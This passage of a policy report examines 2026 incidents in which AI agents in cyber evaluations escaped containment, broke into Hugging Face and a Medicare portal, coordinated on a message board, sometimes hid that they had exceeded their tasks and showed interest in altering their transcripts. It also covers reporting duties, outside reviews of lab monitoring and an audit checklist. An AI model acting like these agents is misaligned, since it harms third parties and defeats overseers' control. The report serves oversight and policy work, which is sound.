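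A request must state its legal basis, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. For the July intrusion, logs, staff interviews and records of how OpenAI had set up its network would be more useful than an evaluation of the model.

In October Virkkunen linked the requests to security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's incidents and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics match those of the August requests, so these may be the same letters. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, published in mid-October, reports that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach or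 imposed a penalty.

The duties already applied in July, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish a failure that ended before that date. It would have a harder time refusing to answer questions about its current controls.

### The United Kingdom

AISI has no comparable powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute entitles it to demand a model, inspect a developer's sandbox, delay a release or fine anyone. It tests models because developers agree to provide them. Developers have no general duty to tell AISI when their own tests go wrong, and no AI-specific law required AISI to report its own test incident in July.

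Voluntary access has worked well in some respects. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, whereas the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express. The EU's legal authority did not by itself secure earlier access. But Britain's voluntary arrangement gives AISI little recourse if a developer refuses access or excludes its internal systems from the test.

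British policy also relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training" (quoted in Delaney and colleagues). This wording covers internal models more clearly than the AI Act does, but no regulator can enforce it.

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but by autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, reintroduced in the House of Lords in 2025, would have created an AI authority and required businesses that develop or use AI to admit independent auditors accredited by that authority. The bill has not become law.

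The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hacking, but its main offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, so prosecutors would face much the same difficulty as under US federal law. A developer based in Britain must still comply with the EU's AI Act if it sells its model in the EU.

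## Should developers have to report these tests and their failures?

Existing laws mostly require a report only after a failure has caused serious harm, so OpenAI probably had no duty to tell anyone about the warning signs of May and June 2026. A broader duty could require developers to report planned tests, the tests' capability results, near misses and incidents.

| What the developer reports | Who would receive it | What they could do with it |
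|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned test | Regulator, in confidence | Ask who has checked the containment and who can stop the run |
| Capability results | Regulator in detail, the public in summary | Warn defenders; judge whether the developer's security suits the model |
| Near miss | Regulator; other developers, without identifying details | Question whether the run should continue; look for the same fault elsewhere |
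| Incident | Affected organisation first, then the regulator, other developers and the public | Shut the intruder out, replace stolen credentials, warn others, investigate |

The case for requiring advance notice is the weakest. Notice of every run would be unmanageable, since Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 runs. A developer could instead give notice once for each new model or test environment, but this would help only if someone had to check the containment before testing began. Anthropic and Irregular both believed their environment was offline, so without such a check they would have told the regulator that it was.

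Developers already publish many capability results when they release a model. Requiring them to report these results would add the most information about models that stay inside the company, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A regulator that knew how well that model could hack might have asked whether one package server was a strong enough barrier, though it would not have learned from the scores that agents had already got past it.

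Reports of near misses and incidents are more valuable because the developer may be the only one who knows what happened. A government that learns of an incident can also warn people with no connection to the developer. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion for businesses and public bodies on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure.

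### Why leave less to the developer's choice?

A developer gains from testing its model, while outsiders bear much of the harm when containment fails. If disclosure is voluntary, the company must weigh its own embarrassment and legal costs against losses that fall mostly on other people, so even well-meaning staff may wait too long to report a failure.

The people harmed often cannot protect themselves because they do not know that anything has happened, as was the case for two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It is unclear how many already knew.

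Other developers also need the information. Anthropic started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had warned the industry in late May that agents were getting online without permission, Anthropic might have searched two months earlier. An earlier search could not have prevented Anthropic's incidents in January and April, but the affected organisations would have heard about them sooner.

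### METR's record of 44 incidents

Voluntary disclosure is also uneven across developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, collected before the July intrusion, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

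Those numbers depend heavily on which companies publish. A company that describes its models' misbehaviour in detail ends up with the longest list, which gives its competitors a reason to disclose less. Requiring every large developer to report would reduce the disadvantage of being candid.

METR scored each of the 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

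We cannot tell from the record how often such behaviour happens. METR picked the 18 cases from its own tests as the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat, and there is no count of all the runs from which the public cases came. METR also warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent had tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.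 METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests that a narrower one could first give the public the basic facts.

### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia showed the harm in waiting for all the facts before reporting. On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that provides statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent was running without the safeguards typical of public models, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. But its task was to research medical spending as part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, so a reporting duty limited to cyber evaluations would not have covered the incident.

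The agent got the server to carry out its instructions, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The case is therefore stronger evidence of delay than of harm.

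Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where agency staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

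OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that this "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to notify people even with partial information. He agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Hugging Face's handling of its own breach shows how early notice can work. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company first announced on 16 July that there had been limited access to internal data and that it was still assessing the effects on customers. It gave a fuller account on 27 July and corrected what it had said about third parties on 30 July. The first announcement was incomplete, but OpenAI could compare it with the stolen credentials it found four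 days later.

A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in; that would have required better monitoring.

A legal deadline does not guarantee prompt notice either. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had disclosed to the privacy regulator. In 117 cases (71%), the agency notified the regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of the breach. A reporting duty on AI developers would need enforcement and a staffed contact point to receive their reports.

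### Three deadlines applied to OpenAI's warning signs

US state laws set reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days, though for a narrower set of events. The table applies each deadline to three signals that OpenAI received before the attack on Hugging Face, on the assumption that the reporting duty covered near misses and that staff recognised each signal as reportable on the day they saw it.

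| Signal | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: an internal team notices agents with disallowed internet access | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: responders find agents using the package server as a route to other systems | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of the server | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

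Seven of the nine reports would have been due before 11 July, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. The 15-day report on the June signal would have been due on the second day of the attack, and the one on the July signal on the day OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

The 27 June signal was the best opportunity. Under either of the shorter deadlines, a regulator would have heard about it while the evaluation was still running, and could have asked why it was continuing and whether the leaders responsible for incident response knew about the agents' message board (they did not).

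If the reporting deadlines had run from the 5 July signal, only the 24-hour report would have been due before OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The regulator would then have had less than a day to respond.

Staff might not have recognised these events as reportable. OpenAI dates the May observation only to "around the same time" as the events of 26 May. It does not say what kind of work the agents were doing, so a duty limited to cyber evaluations might not have applied. In June, the on-call staff decided that the run did not need to stop, and they might well have decided that it did not need reporting either.

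A law could leave less to developers' judgement by listing observable events they must report, such as an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be offline. OpenAI is drafting a similar list for its own staff of behaviours that may require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past a third party's security controls. A regulator could use that list as a starting point.

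The example also works only if the recipient would have acted on the report. If the law required only a report, OpenAI could have filed one on time and carried on with the test. It might have decided differently if it had had to explain that decision to an outsider, but there is no way to know. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that.

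OpenAI did promptly tell JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have established procedures for reporting software flaws to the companies that can fix them. A duty to report near misses would create a similar routine for reporting what agents do.

### Could reports leak dangerous or valuable details?

A detailed report could help attackers by describing a model's hacking methods or the gaps in a developer's monitoring. Competitors could also learn about an unreleased model from it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish only general summaries and send sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. Some information could become public after a short delay.

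Even confidential reports still make whoever stores them a target. METR (2026), which holds confidential information from developers, reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. A regulator would need strong security too, and developers could leave working attack methods out of their first reports.

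### Would legal exposure discourage candour?

A developer that reports an intrusion may give prosecutors evidence. Australia's taskforce on the Medicare case is considering whether anyone committed a crime, and California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's admission that it repeatedly lost control of its agents. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to report as little as possible. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to disclose could also discourage developers from examining their own practices closely.

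Aviation offers a partial answer. In the United States, NASA runs a system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems in confidence. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if people report them within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

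Reports of near misses are useful in aviation partly because investigators can compare many of them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a system that sorts the causes of aviation incidents into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences. In OpenAI's case, the advice to let the June run continue would count as poor supervision, and the credentials that many research workloads shared might count as an organisational influence.

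Anonymity would be harder in AI than in aviation because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. A report that mentions a particular model or an unusual test could easily identify the company. Companies have shared two incidents anonymously with METR, which suggests some exchange is possible, but a regulator would probably have to combine several cases before sharing them widely.

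A similar rule for AI could limit the use of near-miss reports in penalty cases but give no such protection once an outsider has suffered harm. Developers would still have to notify victims. It would sometimes be hard to tell whether an outsider had been harmed. For example, on 26 May OpenAI's agents used login tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, but OpenAI has not said that this harmed those users.

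### Would regulators drown in trivial reports?

Agents try to cheat on tests often enough that reporting every attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Developers could file urgent reports only when an agent gets through a containment barrier or interacts with a third party's systems, and count lesser misbehaviour in a periodic report.

A limit like this would probably keep the number of reports manageable, since Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found no other case as serious as its four known incidents. If OpenAI had filed a separate report on each of the 80 or more losses of control it admitted to California, a small team could have read them all.

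### How much would reporting cost?

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a developer must list its internal models and set up a procedure. Later reports could reuse material the company already prepares for regulators. They did not measure these costs, and finding incidents can cost far more than reporting them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 specialised processors.

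A duty to report only known incidents would be much cheaper, but a company could keep its costs down by not looking for incidents. Legislators would also have to require a minimum standard of monitoring, at least for tests in which a developer has removed other safeguards. Monitoring runs as they happen might also reduce the need for expensive searches later.

Some developers may accept a duty to report. OpenAI told an Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The Australian government was considering a mandatory scheme for AI-related security incidents.

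### What the reports would contain

Two papers from 2026 propose what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. Delaney and colleagues would require a report on any internal system that poses a higher risk than the developer's released models, including one with fewer safeguards. The developer would have to argue that its use of the system is acceptably safe, addressing whether the model could cause serious harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the chance to do so undetected.

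As evidence, developers would list any worrying behaviour they had seen, even if it did no damage. The threshold would be "deliberately low", so the message board of May 2026 would almost certainly have qualified. Developers would also have to explain why they did not expect their own models to repeat serious misbehaviour seen at another company. Every other developer would have had to give such an explanation after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

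Delaney and colleagues recommend a report at least every three months, and an update within 14 days if an event undermines the safety argument. If the 27 June alert had triggered an update, that update would have been due on 11 July, the day the attack on Hugging Face's production servers began. This schedule suits a considered assessment better than an urgent warning.

The paper by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues covers capabilities, uses, safety measures and internal governance. It recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. To limit the burden, developers could start with four questions:

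- Which worrying behaviours do they monitor for, and how would they respond?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question is the most relevant to the July intrusion, because OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs but did not stop the test. However, the paper concerns models that do sensitive work for the developer, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, so it might not cover a model that is only taking a hacking test. Neither paper's proposals would require a developer to give notice before a particular test.

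Ezell and colleagues focus on what investigators need after an incident. The initial report would identify the exact model version, its settings and the tools available to the agent, and include a redacted log of the agent's actions. The developer would keep the complete log, including the model's written reasoning, and records of recent changes to the model. Investigators could request these records and, in serious cases, access to the same model to recreate the event.

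That makes the retention period important. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic then kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. Cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards meet both conditions. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted its test records after 30 days.

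Even a detailed report can be wrong or leave out something important. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check the report against its models and systems.

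## What have outside reviews inside the laboratories shown?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers into their offices to examine non-public systems and records. The researchers found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring and challenged two points in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. But the companies controlled the access and could remove material from the public reports, and the researchers did not check OpenAI's repairs.

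METR carried out most of these reviews, sometimes with Redwood Research. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments. Developers do give it access to their models and free usage credits.

### How the terms compared

| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | OpenAI, pilot review | Anthropic, research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Part of the systems that monitor and secure internal agents | The agents' conduct; OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July | The monitoring system as it stood up to 21 July | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
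| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Staff | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from each | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff |
| Material seen | Internal systems | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Internal data, about 15 interviews and a private risk report |
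| Payment to METR | No fee | No fee; API credits worth about $400,000 | No fee, under METR's general policy | No fee; free tokens |
| Control over publication | Full report went to Anthropic; some METR staff saw a redacted version | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could describe the scope and terms | OpenAI could redact; the reviewers could not disclose the redactions | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
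| Were fixes verified? | METR expected the findings to help Anthropic improve its monitoring | Planned fixes were out of scope | No | The review did not concern fixes |

### Weaknesses in internal monitoring

In the March exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In its June progress report, METR (2026) nonetheless concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat. Unlike the researcher, who had planned in private, a model would have to plan under observation.

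That conclusion depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intentions, but a monitor that relied on that reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

Few people can check the March result. Even within METR, only some staff received the 26-page report, and their copies were redacted, according to the website 4o4-ai.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise that METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

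The pilot began on the day OpenAI disclosed its link to the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers assessed the monitoring system only as it existed up to that date. Their findings are therefore evidence about OpenAI's controls around the time of the intrusion. They are much weaker evidence about its later controls, because OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers were there.

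OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. The reviewers had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to independently disclose those redactions, so readers cannot tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

METR published a statement of its general approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Under the approach to transparency described in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR may disclose whether a developer has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. The pilot at OpenAI took place before METR published the statement and fell short of that standard.

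### Reviews with less access

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that agents used inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. METR tested internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and gave each company a private report.

According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. This arrangement shows that competing developers can accept the same review at the same time, which makes it harder for one to blame an unfavourable finding on unusual terms.

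METR can use fewer resources by staying outside the company and reading an unredacted version of its risk report. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the 11 February version and then a revision received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. This kind of review can improve the developer's argument and correct the public record, but it cannot show whether a sandbox is offline or whether anyone responds to an alert.

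### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI planned for METR and Redwood to spend two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first private report, the three researchers questioned how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify this and run more experiments. In their second report, the researchers pointed out gaps. OpenAI then invited them back again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

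The extra visits made the findings more reliable. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened the report's scientific value. On the third visit, the researchers also learned that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' work was part of an agent's name. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have rested on less evidence and might have repeated this basic mistake.

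The investigation went beyond OpenAI's account of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face and whether they had altered records of their own actions. METR also found that at least 20% of the agents in its data had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases it saw, no agent said its reason was to fool a person.

METR also worked out how the agents organised themselves. While active, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others.

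Soon after the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. An evaluator who tested a single agent, or read transcripts one at a time, might have missed how readily agents would join an attack that others had started.

But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training, or the company's own investigation process. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims. The public therefore has separate accounts of the attack from the company and from outsiders, and neither is an audit of the other.

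Redaction does not seem to have affected this report much. The private report contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantitative details. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

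### Did OpenAI have too much control?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the investigation for being short and relying on AI to read the evidence. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, who wrote in August that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes the broader criticism that companies under review still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

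METR defends the exercise as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let it use models at unusually high rates to analyse them. OpenAI staff answered questions and collected data during a busy time. METR also argues that it is valuable to involve outsiders while the developer is still working out what happened.

OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free API credits, which cover the cost of using OpenAI's models. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI therefore provided the main tools for an investigation into its own agents. Without the credits, a reviewer would have had to find the money elsewhere or analyse far fewer transcripts.

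The strongest reason for doubt comes from METR's own report. In a footnote, METR says it was aware that its conduct might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR still stands by its substantive claims.

The report gives some support for that confidence, since it contradicts OpenAI on whether agents had altered records. It is harder to know how the concern affected emphasis and tone, because readers cannot compare the published report with the one METR might have written if its future access had not depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

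AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to the Reuters report published by The Straits Times. That worry may justify escorts and company-owned devices, but it is a weaker reason to stop reviewers from saying that something has been removed.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR was also investigating the intrusions by Anthropic's models, Tom's Guide reported in early October. Anthropic had come across the January incident while collecting transcripts for the inquiry.

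This inquiry is separate from METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That work does not explain how Anthropic's evaluations went wrong, but it is the best evidence so far of how redaction can affect an outside review.

### What Anthropic removed

METR worked on the research-speed assessment for eleven weeks. It interviewed Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used most of the free tokens for data analysis.

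METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

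Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

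This is a serious argument for redacting research methods, since publishing them could speed up competitors. But the redactions also mean that the public must largely trust METR's judgement. Ajeya Cotra took part in METR's Hugging Face investigation but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in her own name. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If the field had agreed tests, an outsider's verdict could carry weight even if the data stayed private. Since it doesn't, other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the verdict is sound.

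Even so, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

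In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same right to redact this review, but METR could describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. How much a developer withholds under a redaction right therefore depends on the subject and on how the developer uses the right, as well as on the wording of the agreement.

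### Promises of employee-like access

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and promised "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones. Neither promise settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to, as a CNBC article carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out.

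On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

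Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms limit Anthropic much more than those for the research-speed assessment, which let it redact any non-public information. McCandlish said the assessment began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so November's heavy redactions do not show how Anthropic will behave under the new terms.

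According to UA.News, Anthropic has three levels of evaluators, each with different terms. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level. Those at the middle level can publish without the company's approval but receive less information than METR. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

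Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator raises a different concern about independence. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and Tom's Guide reports the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a valuable business relationship to protect.

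In November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four evaluate AI models for safety risks, and OpenAI agreed different terms with each. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | Published terms |
|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", which OpenAI did not define |
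| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI, which can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
| Transluce | Access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which it will use to monitor training and help fix unwanted behaviour |

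OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outsiders should ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Goodfire's role goes beyond assessment to helping OpenAI correct its models, so it may later have to judge the results of its own work.

OpenAI can choose which staff an assessor meets, which could limit what the assessor learns about a failure. In June 2026, an assessor who met only the leaders responsible for incident response might never have heard about the agents' message board.

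Staff may also be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to the article in Formosa Deportiva, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to hosting outside assessors. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

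## What should an audit of such a test check?

An auditor should first ask why each safeguard was off. A developer may have to switch off refusals and classifiers to find out how well a model can hack. But it can keep isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the run, because an agent can attack its intended target with all of these in place. None of the outside reviews published in 2026 followed a cyber evaluation from approval to restart. The checklist below covers that whole process, drawing on that year's failures and the practices testers adopted afterwards.

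| Step | What the auditor would ask for |
|---|---|
| Reduced safeguards | A list of what is off, and how each item would have distorted the measurement |
| Approval | The name of the person who approved the test, and what they knew about the model's abilities |
| Task and scope | Evidence that the task has a legitimate solution; the exact wording of the limits |
| Containment | Results of a connection test just before the run, and of attempts to break out |
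| Shared services | Every service and credential the agents can reach, including by indirect routes |
| Monitoring | All alerts, including those that staff dismissed, and the response times |
| Authority to stop | Who was on duty with the power to end the run; results of a drill |
| Log retention | Complete logs, kept where agents cannot alter them, and the planned deletion date |
| Notification | When staff learned of any effect on outsiders, and when they told them |
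| Restart | The cause of the failure, proof that the repair works, and who approved the restart |

### Which safeguards can stay on

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without classifiers to measure its models' full capability, but that does not automatically justify leaving out action review too. A reviewing model given the scope of the exercise could allow an attack on the test target and block one on a shared server.

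Monitoring can lower a score if it ends legitimate runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that existing tools flag most of the hacking that a cyber test requires. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends giving the monitor the test's scope, so that it ends a run only when the agent leaves it. An auditor should still ask how many runs the monitor ended wrongly and whether the tester repeated them.

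Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools, and now requires its staff to justify it each time. If agents need access only to download tools, the tester could supply the tools in advance.

### Would stricter instructions change the score?

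In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its product instructions and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the baseline. OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models solved in each condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the instructions also made them worse at hacking.

The score might be lower because the instructions stop agents from collecting flags by routes that should not count, which would make it more accurate. It might also be lower because a general warning against harmful actions discourages an agent from building the exploit it is supposed to build, in which case the test would understate the agent's capability.

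To find out, OpenAI could run the same tasks with and without the instructions, keep everything else the same, and count only solutions that use the given flaw. In its published comparison, OpenAI changed both the harness and the instructions. It also names Codex, its coding product, in one description of the result and ChatGPT in another, so an auditor would first have to establish which product's set-up OpenAI tested.

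A precise statement of scope seems less likely than a general warning to hide a model's capability. Anthropic advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the claim is false, as it was in Irregular's environment, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

Even a very effective instruction would leave some risk in a large test. If an instruction had stopped 99% of the roughly 700 agents that joined the July attack, seven would still have taken part. A single agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on 10 July and shared them with the others. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

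### Checking the environment before the run

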